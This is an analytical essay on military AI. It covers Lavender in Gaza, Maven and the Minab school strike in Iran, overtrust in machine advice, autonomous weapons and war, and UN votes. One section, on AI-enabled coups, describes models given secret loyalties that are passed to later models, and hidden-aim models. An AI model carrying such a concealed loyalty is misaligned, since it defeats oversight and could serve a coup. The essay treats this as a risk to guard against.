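Most of the detailed claims about Lavender come from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to Abraham (2024), the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were a militant. At its peak, it listed about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Around two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers treat a listing almost as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds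 on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

The 90 percent in this account is the share of listed people who were members, so it resembles the strict row of the table. If it held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. But the same officer said they lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that at times the software began to list police officers and civil defence workers. A check made at one threshold is weak evidence of how accurate the names added at a lower one were. Confirming that a target is male also can't detect a man listed by mistake. The officer said such mistakes were common when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

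The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said that analysts must independently check every target.

Israel's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Such software learns from data on a set of suspected militants and a much larger set of people whose status nobody has confirmed. A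 book by the unit's commander suggests signs it might use, including being in a chat group with a suspect and frequently changing phone or address, though families fleeing bombardment also change their phones and addresses.

Both sides may be partly right about the checks, since the official procedure may have required a real check that some units skipped. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have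 overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. Nobody has published how many of the listed people Israel attacked, or how many of those were civilians.

### Twenty civilians per strike

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, before any AI-generated list could have made much difference, Israel's military leadership issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even if the target was one of Hamas's lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, Kingsley reports, officers often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. Sometimes they could risk five, and rarely ten or more. The order also made warning shots optional, and officers rarely used them.

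Israel attacked Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, twice. In 2014 the air force telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile before destroying the house, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning, and the bomb killed him and 20 members of his extended family. Israeli intelligence had known who he was for at least nine years, so AI is not needed to explain the higher death toll.

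An invented example illustrates why limits on bystander deaths matter. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, ten of them because software wrongly listed the man living there as a target, and each bomb kills the man and five bystanders. The bombs kill 510 civilians, including the ten misidentified men. With perfect identification, the army would bomb only the 90 correct homes and kill 450 civilians, 60 fewer. If it kept the faulty list but limited the harm to one bystander per strike, it would kill 110 civilians, 400 fewer than in the original case.

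But the software also affects how many homes the army can bomb. Abraham's main source said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war. Permission to attack tens of thousands of them would have been little use without a fast way to find them. If officers working by hand could have found only ten of the 100 men in the time available, with the same share of errors, about 51 civilians would have died instead of 510. So AI probably did most harm in Gaza by letting the army use its permissive rules so often, and less by misidentifying people.

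Later events also suggest that rules and pace matter. From November 2023, Israel tightened some of its rules and began to save ammunition. According to Gaza's health ministry, whose figures Israel disputes, Israeli attacks killed more than 15,000 people in the first two months of the war and more than 30,000 over roughly the next year. By that count, average monthly deaths fell from about 7,500 to about 2,400, while the same kinds of software remained available. However, the figures include fighters, and much else changed, including where people were living and how the army fought.

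Israel estimated how many civilians were in a building with a crude method that didn't require AI. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then assumed that the same share had left the target building. This worked badly when people had no electricity to charge their phones, or when several families crowded into one home. The estimates also went out of date. In November 2023, a strike aimed at a money changer killed two women after he had already left. Officers had last checked his location seven hours earlier.

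### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the software existed. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

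Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other sources on a single map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target, and the operator can compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, order a strike and watch the result. Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. In a series of American exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as one with more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

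Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that people always make the final decision to shoot, RTÉ reports. The number of strikes doesn't show how many targets the AI found, because some targets, including a compound in the southern town of Minab, had been in military databases for years.

### The school at Minab

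On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, gives the fullest account, based partly on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility when staff fed it into Maven, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

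The officials said that some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

With Maven, staff could prepare lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's main civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 percent. The team at Central Command, which ran the attack, shrank from ten people to one, and no protection staff reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. It is unknown whether one would have saved the school.

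Former military officials quoted by Military Times blame humans and not AI, because people had failed to update the records. Armies made this kind of mistake before AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after officers misidentified the building and relied on databases that did not show the embassy's new address. But blaming only humans is too simple for Minab, because on the account of the inquiry's officials AI also contributed, along with the old data, the rush and the missing staff, though nobody can say how much. The officials describe people who were in a hurry and thought the software was checking something it wasn't. They don't accuse the software of mistaking a school for a base.

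That account may still change. In October the Pentagon was planning to hold back its report on the school strike until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A United Nations fact-finding mission said in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. Critics blame AI for other civilian deaths in Iran, but no public inquiry appears to have confirmed a case.

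### How people treat a machine's advice

The staff who expected Maven to catch old data resemble the pilots who believed a false engine-fire warning in a simulator, and experiments on choosing targets have found similar overtrust in machines. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments with more than 500 people in total. Participants briefly saw pictures, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. They then had to recall the symbol on one of the pictures and decide whether to fire a missile at the place it showed. A robot commented on each answer, and participants could change their minds.

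The robot's advice was random, but participants reversed their decision in most cases when it disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the advice to about 50 percent after it, which is no better than chance. This is a large effect, but the participants were students and online volunteers, and the task made them unsure of their own memory. The drop also came from following random advice. If participants had deferred as readily to a system that was right 90 percent of the time, they would have made better decisions than they did alone.

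*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answer after advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make them trust AI more without making them much better at spotting its mistakes.

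Neither experiment tested serving officers, who are trained and face consequences for their errors but also work under pressures that no laboratory can reproduce. Few public experiments have tested the people who approve strikes. The nearest evidence comes from real operations, such as the 2003 case in which a Patriot operator accepted the wrong identification of a British jet.

### The case that AI makes war more precise

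People also make terrible targeting decisions without AI. In August 2021, American drone crews in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours, convinced that its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. Anger and fear make such decisions worse. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

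Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines could do better because they don't need to protect themselves, so they can wait until they are sure. The American government argued more broadly, in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, that AI could make commanders more aware of civilians near a target, predict the effects of a strike better and hit military targets more accurately. One of Abraham's sources, speaking from experience, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

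AI could also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did most of the gathering, the same staff could spend far longer studying each target. CSIS therefore argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less careful.

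The Minab case offers some support for this. The school had a website and was active on social media, so a program that compared military records with public information might have detected the school. Since the strike, Palantir has added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools have already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

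AI could plausibly reduce civilian harm, but only if armies use it for that purpose. In Gaza and Iran, commanders seem to have used most of the time they saved to attack more targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel has used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. The technology also makes mistakes. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven recognises objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people recognised tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, though Maven has improved since then.

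Greater precision might not reduce total civilian deaths. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but allowed ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die. Supporters of AI targeting can reply that a faster campaign may save lives by ending a war sooner. That could be true in a particular war, but better target recognition isn't evidence that faster campaigns end wars sooner.

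To show that AI protects civilians, an army would need to compare similar strikes planned with and without it, under the same rules and with similar weapons. For each strike, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, how long a person spent reviewing the recommendation, how many civilian deaths the planners expected and how many people died. No army has published such data. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in Iran. Eleven officers told the New York Times that Israel's military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews, so Israel may not have the data.

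An army could partly test how AI-assisted targeting affects civilians outside combat. It could give two groups of officers the same past target files, including some that led to disasters such as those in Kabul and Minab, let only one group use the software, and count how many mistakes each group caught.

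## Would governments use force more readily if machines did the fighting?

Autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths even if they never hit the wrong person, because governments might fight more wars. This is the main argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who expect a more violent world even on the generous assumption that the weapons will harm no more civilians than human soldiers would. Better software doesn't solve the problem they describe, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

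The argument is that governments would use force more readily if machines did the dangerous work at the front, because they could go to war without losing many of their own soldiers. Machines would have to replace infantry as well as pilots, since most of the soldiers killed in a land war are infantry.

Fewer deaths among a country's own troops weaken opposition to war at home. The key assumption is that voters turn against wars mainly because of these deaths, rather than the expense, the prospect of losing or the harm to foreigners. Weaker opposition in turn makes force more attractive to leaders, provided that some already want to fight and are held back only by fear of a backlash.

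Finally, wars could become more common. A strong country could attack a weak one with little protest at home, and rivals of similar strength could start small clashes while risking fewer soldiers. Some of these clashes may grow or draw in larger powers, and the harm would depend mostly on how often that happens. But total deaths could rise even if each war became less deadly. If machines halved the deaths in an average war and governments fought three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by 50 percent.

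Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect the weaker side to change its methods. A country that can't kill the invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. With fewer people on the battlefield, there would be fewer witnesses, so governments could hide war crimes more easily and might overestimate how well their weapons work.

Political scientists call the public's reluctance to lose soldiers casualty aversion, and it has clearly influenced some governments. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, President Clinton announced within days that American troops would leave Somalia. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and Clinton had said at the start that he did not intend to send ground troops. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could keep bombing Libya past a 60-day legal limit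 without approval from Congress, partly on the grounds that American forces were in little danger. But Russia's leaders have kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so casualties restrain some governments much more than others.

### Asking voters about drones

Remotely piloted drones offer the best available test, because they already keep their crews out of danger. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke gave made-up news stories about a planned attack in Yemen to more than 3,000 Americans. The 12 stories, each read by about 300 people, varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose (hitting terrorists, stopping mass killings, punishing a state for threatening oil shipments, or saving a foreign government from violent overthrow). The drone stories said no American personnel would be at risk. The stories about piloted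 aircraft said the targets probably had no weapons that could reach them, and those about ground troops left readers to judge the danger.

Readers preferred drones to ground troops for all four purposes, and preferred them to piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. Average support started just below "somewhat approve" and moved only a little towards "somewhat disapprove" when the weapon changed. Using drones instead of ground troops affected support about as much as the reader's sex did. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would probably not make an unpopular war popular.

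In a 2014 poll, taken while Americans were debating whether to bomb the Islamic State, more people wanted to use piloted aircraft together with drones and cruise missiles than wanted to use only drones and cruise missiles, which put no American at risk. Perhaps they thought the combination would work better. If so, voters care about winning as well as protecting their soldiers.

Even the modest effect in the experiment may have another cause. Readers who learn that the government has chosen drones may infer that the area is too dangerous for troops, and react to that. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) reports three experiments designed to prevent this inference by leading readers to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support no longer differed between the two. This is evidence against the claim that safer weapons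 by themselves win over voters. Real governments choose drones deliberately, though, so they may still gain some support from what voters infer from that choice.

The survey evidence also has gaps. Experiments on autonomous weapons have relied almost entirely on American respondents and have often described the targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* All the drone experiments asked about an attack that had not happened yet. Opposition to a long war can grow as more of a country's soldiers die, and a survey that presents a single news story can't reproduce that. The surveys may therefore underestimate how much casualties matter after the first few months.

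Walsh and Schulzke point out that a drone pilot thousands of kilometres away is already safe, so making the drone autonomous can't make the pilot any safer. In air strikes, autonomy therefore adds little to the effect that drones already have. It would matter more on the ground, but researchers have not yet run an experiment asking people about an invasion by machines.

### Losing a machine

The question also applies to decisions made after a fight has started. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, studied what military professionals recommend after an enemy shoots down one of their aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to write a plan for an American commander. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. In otherwise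 identical scenarios, four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

None of the teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams suggested diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. A player on one of these teams joked about sending Katunia the bill, and the team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". A colonel on one of the teams that lost a crew said that the gloves were off, and two of those three teams wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

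Only seven teams took part, but all three that had lost a crew proposed strikes and none of the other four did. If three teams were going to propose strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, varying what happened to the pilot. The officers recommended milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't explain the whole difference.

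Real incidents fit the pattern, with some complications. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, although it had already been bombing rebels there. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States replied with a cyberattack. But he also said he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due to begin. The loss of a crew does not always lead to retaliation either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people, and the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

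### More incidents, smaller ones

These findings seem to conflict, but both could have the same cause. A government risks less by sending a drone over disputed territory because nobody is aboard, so it sends more of them. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents and security officials, as well as voters, were more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. A rival also risks less by shooting down a drone, and players in another of his wargames were more willing to do so. The drone's owner then has less reason to retaliate. Incidents therefore become more frequent but less likely to escalate.

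MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*, gives a recent example. Russia had often flown drones into NATO countries, which typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them but didn't try to shoot them down.

Whether drones make a large war more or less likely depends on how much they raise the number of incidents and how much they lower the chance that each one escalates. Nobody has measured either. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a decade with piloted aircraft, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming a serious crisis. They can expect one serious crisis a decade. If drones raise the number of incidents to 50 and lower the chance to 1 percent, the rivals can expect one every two decades. If the chance falls only to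 4 percent, they can expect two a decade. Drones make the rivals safer only if the chance of escalation falls by a larger factor than the number of incidents rises. That chance may not stay low, either. Lin-Greenberg expects harsher responses if one side keeps losing drones, and several players in his wargame wanted to threaten force if Katunia shot down another.

Lin-Greenberg's wargames covered only unarmed reconnaissance, and nobody died on either side in the drone version. If a machine attacked a town and killed people, their government would have the usual reasons to retaliate. In RAND's wargame, players destroyed each other's uncrewed craft fairly freely until one side sank a crewed submarine. Restraint after losing a machine is therefore reassuring about patrols and surveillance, but it is a poor guide to a strong country's invasion of a weak one, the case that most worries Simmons-Edler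 and colleagues. Lin-Greenberg considers the effect of greater autonomy an open question.

### Small wars and great powers

More small wars would be a disaster for the people living through them, whether or not any great power joined in, and they could also lead to larger wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) looks at wars that don't begin between great powers, including civil wars, regional wars and conflicts in which outside powers arm opposing sides. For such a war to become a great-power war, great powers must get involved on opposing sides, their involvement must create pressure to escalate, and attempts to de-escalate must fail. AI could make each of these more likely. Cheap autonomous weapons make it easier to help one side and deny doing so, and faster fighting leaves less time for diplomacy.

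The Cold War is the main evidence against this. It included dozens of such conflicts, and none led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to skill and some luck. The superpowers had developed ways to communicate in a crisis, they usually had hours to decide, and their local allies were independent enough that one ally's blunder didn't automatically commit its patron. Kempkey and colleagues think AI may weaken some of these protections.

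Even if none of 40 independent conflicts escalated, the true chance of escalation could still be as high as about 7 percent per conflict. The record of zero also depends on counting only the two superpowers. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea for more than two years, which counts as a case if China was a great power in 1950. Soviet pilots also flew secretly against Americans in that war, and both governments kept quiet about it. This supports another point in the paper, that help a government can deny may prevent escalation as well as encourage involvement. Russia used local forces in eastern Ukraine for eight years, and the worst confrontation with NATO came only after it invaded openly in 2022.

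Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that wars of this kind speed up the development and spread of military AI. They cite an estimate that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Lessons from Russia's use of Iranian designs in Ukraine have also shaped weapons that later reached the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. They consider it "genuinely open" whether this faster spread makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones may favour defenders, as they seem to in Ukraine, where they have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, and arms races don't reliably end in war.

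Overall, they think it "likely" that more small wars would raise the chance of a great-power war, but they are much surer of the direction than the size of the increase, which could be tiny. The last step in the argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues is therefore the least secure if it refers to a great-power war. It is easier to believe if it refers to more conflicts like those already under way. Researchers counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records begin in 1946.

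### Soldiers who refuse

Rulers also use force against their own people, and soldiers can restrain them by refusing orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the government removed him and other soldiers carried out the killings. Still, even a dictator has to keep enough soldiers willing to obey, which means paying them, favouring their commanders and avoiding orders that too many of them would reject.

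Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. The simplest way is to replace soldiers with machines openly loyal to one person. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority if the two conflict, and in some situations the robots follow illegal orders.

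Machines could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later models and eventually to weapons the army bought. Researchers have already made simple models whose aims stay hidden until a chosen moment. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would still be very difficult to secretly give a major system such a loyalty, but they expected it to become much easier once AI does most AI development.

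A third danger is that a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to hack the army's machines or quickly develop their own weapons. They might not need a large force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to forbid their models to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and protect them even from the companies' senior executives. They also want companies to give several independent groups access to their strongest systems. They argue that governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Using several suppliers seems especially valuable because, even if every inspection missed a hidden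 loyalty, one company's machines would still face machines that it doesn't control.

These scenarios assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. A ruler who only wanted to clear protesters from a square would need much less, perhaps just armed machines that could move through a crowd and fire when told to, so this smaller danger could arrive earlier. A machine army might also prevent some coups, because officers need soldiers to follow them, and a well-designed machine might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript. The people who write and update the machines' instructions would then have much of the power that soldiers have now.

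### What would still hold governments back

Military machines still depend on people. A Predator costs just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for the crewed MC-12, but Lin-Greenberg notes that the price leaves out the support staff and bases that drones require. An army of robots would need mechanics, ammunition, spare parts and officers to pass on orders, and some of these people could refuse to cooperate. In a democracy, the legislature could also refuse to fund it. These checks are real but weaker than those that come with relying on soldiers. A ruler who depends on 2,000 technicians instead of 100,000 soldiers has far fewer people to reward and watch, and technicians in a depot don't have to see the people the robots are used against.

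Starting a war would also still carry other risks. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought heavy sanctions and led Finland and Sweden to join NATO, and both would probably have happened even if robots had led the attack. A government can also lose territory in a war it starts. The prediction that weak countries would respond with terrorism partly weakens the argument that there would be more wars, because a leader who expected to expose civilians instead of soldiers might hold back. But leaders who start wars often expect to win quickly, so these risks may not deter them.

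Cheap machines can help a small country defend itself with few soldiers, as Ukraine's drones have shown. But attacks on Ukrainian lines hurt Russia so much partly because its soldiers die in them. If the attackers were machines, the defenders would be destroying equipment, and the attack could continue for as long as factories replaced it. Drones may therefore deter an invasion by soldiers better than an invasion by machines. For now, an invasion by soldiers is the more pressing concern. Ukraine has captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, but no army has taken and held a city that way.

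Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that armies use autonomous weapons only alongside a substantial number of their own people on the battlefield, and never in all-machine formations. A government would be deliberately putting soldiers in danger, partly so that voters would care, and few governments would stick to this once soldiers began to die. The proposal also includes independent observers in the command centres that run these weapons, and public reports on what the weapons did. A legislature could also require its own approval for any sustained attack, whether or not soldiers are at risk, which would close the gap that the Obama administration used in Libya.

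## Which governments acknowledge the danger, and what exactly do they acknowledge?

On 1 December 2025, 164 governments voted in the UN General Assembly for resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and six voted against it. One paragraph of the resolution lists the harm these weapons could do to international peace and security. The Assembly also voted on that paragraph separately, and no government voted against it, not even the United States, Russia and Israel, which had rejected the resolution as a whole.

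### The harms on the list

The governments that backed the paragraph said they were concerned about an emerging arms race, worse conflicts and humanitarian crises, miscalculations, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and the spread of the weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", which would include terrorists and rebel groups. The 2023 version covered only an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Governments added the other harms in 2024.

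The evidence for these fears varies widely. An arms race is already visible, but the evidence for escalation is still mostly indirect. The resolution lists them all as "possible" consequences, so a government could vote for the paragraph without taking a view on how likely any of them is.

The list omits some of the worst scenarios, such as a deliberate massacre by a swarm or a ruler replacing soldiers with machines that will fire on protesters. Elsewhere in the text, governments refer to humanitarian, legal, technological and ethical "challenges and concerns" without explaining them. They also recognise that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. The resolution covers only autonomous weapons, and decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven fall under a separate resolution on military AI.

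### Four years of votes

Governments vote on each resolution twice. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and has the same 193 members as the General Assembly, votes in the autumn. The full Assembly, or plenary, usually votes in December. The two results shouldn't be added together, because the same states vote both times, and they should be compared with care, because attendance varies.

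The table combines UN records with figures from three other sources. Figures for the 2023 plenary vote and both 2024 votes come from Human Rights Watch (2024), those for 2025 from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

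| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | Governments against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Plenary, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Plenary, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
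| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Plenary, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

No plenary result for 2026 was available in early December.

Support has hardly changed since 2023, when 164 governments voted for that year's text in committee. In December 2024, 166 voted in favor, which Human Rights Watch called a record. Support dipped to 152 in the plenary vote between the two, largely because ten fewer governments took part than in committee.

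The changes are easier to see among the 15 states that abstained in December 2024, which included Ukraine and five eastern NATO members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania). A year later, the three Baltic states and Romania voted for the resolution in committee, while Poland abstained again. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records no vote by Ukraine on the resolution as a whole, although Ukraine has more experience with AI-guided drones than almost any other country.

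### Military AI and nuclear command

The resolution on military AI drew even more support, with 167 votes for, five against and five abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution committed governments to very little, mainly three days of informal talks in Geneva. Ukraine and Turkey were among its sponsors, though Turkey abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution. Governments that make or use such weapons may find it easier to discuss military AI in general than to back a text that points towards negotiations on a particular weapon.

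States that had doubts about the military AI text objected for different reasons. Iran abstained partly because it considered it too early to say that existing law fully applies to AI, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate. Its delegate also insisted that every state has a right to these technologies and that a few countries must not monopolise them. Belarus complained that the text lacked clear definitions. Russia said the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" because its sponsors had built it around the idea of "responsible" use.

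The Assembly split much more deeply over AI in nuclear command. It voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, for a new resolution demanding that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not.

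This can be consistent with the promise Britain, France and the United States jointly made in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise leaves room for AI in warning and communications systems, which the resolution also covers. A government could sincerely intend to leave every launch decision to its leader and still refuse to let the Assembly set terms for those systems.

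The vote also resembles older disputes about nuclear disarmament. On the same day, 119 governments voted for a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, almost the same number as for the text on nuclear command. Similar totals don't prove that the same governments supported both, but nuclear powers and their allies may see a text that asks for human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" as one more disarmament resolution. The United States had a further reason to oppose it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects the American vote with President Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI. Opposition to this resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

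### How the large powers have moved

The United States has changed its position most sharply. It voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and against them in 2025 and 2026. Its votes on military AI resolutions changed in the same way between 2024 and 2025. Even when it voted in favour, it had reservations. In 2023 its delegate welcomed a report by the Secretary-General but opposed any process that would compete with the talks in Geneva under the CCW, the 1980 convention on conventional weapons.

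In 2025 the American delegate still praised the Geneva talks but complained that the resolution went beyond what governments had agreed there, according to a transcript by UN Transcripts. The United States objected much more broadly to the military AI text, with its delegate saying the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". In October 2026 the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", PressAfrik reports. "Superintelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

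None of these statements denies that autonomous weapons are dangerous. The American delegation voted in committee for the paragraph of the 2025 resolution that calls for a multilateral approach to the "challenges and concerns posed by autonomous weapons systems", but then voted against the resolution as a whole. It disagreed about who should deal with the problem and what they should promise.

Russia has voted against every resolution on autonomous weapons. It accepts that international humanitarian law applies to them but sees no need for new law and opposes what it calls "artificial bans". It also objects to describing the weapons only in terms of risk. Its delegate argued in 2025 that autonomous weapons can do their job better than weapons operated by people and can make errors and miscalculations less likely. That claim and the Assembly's list of harms could both be true, because a weapon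 could mistake fewer cars for tanks and still lead a rival government to misread an attack. The delegate said Russia would abstain on the list but urged others to vote against the whole text.

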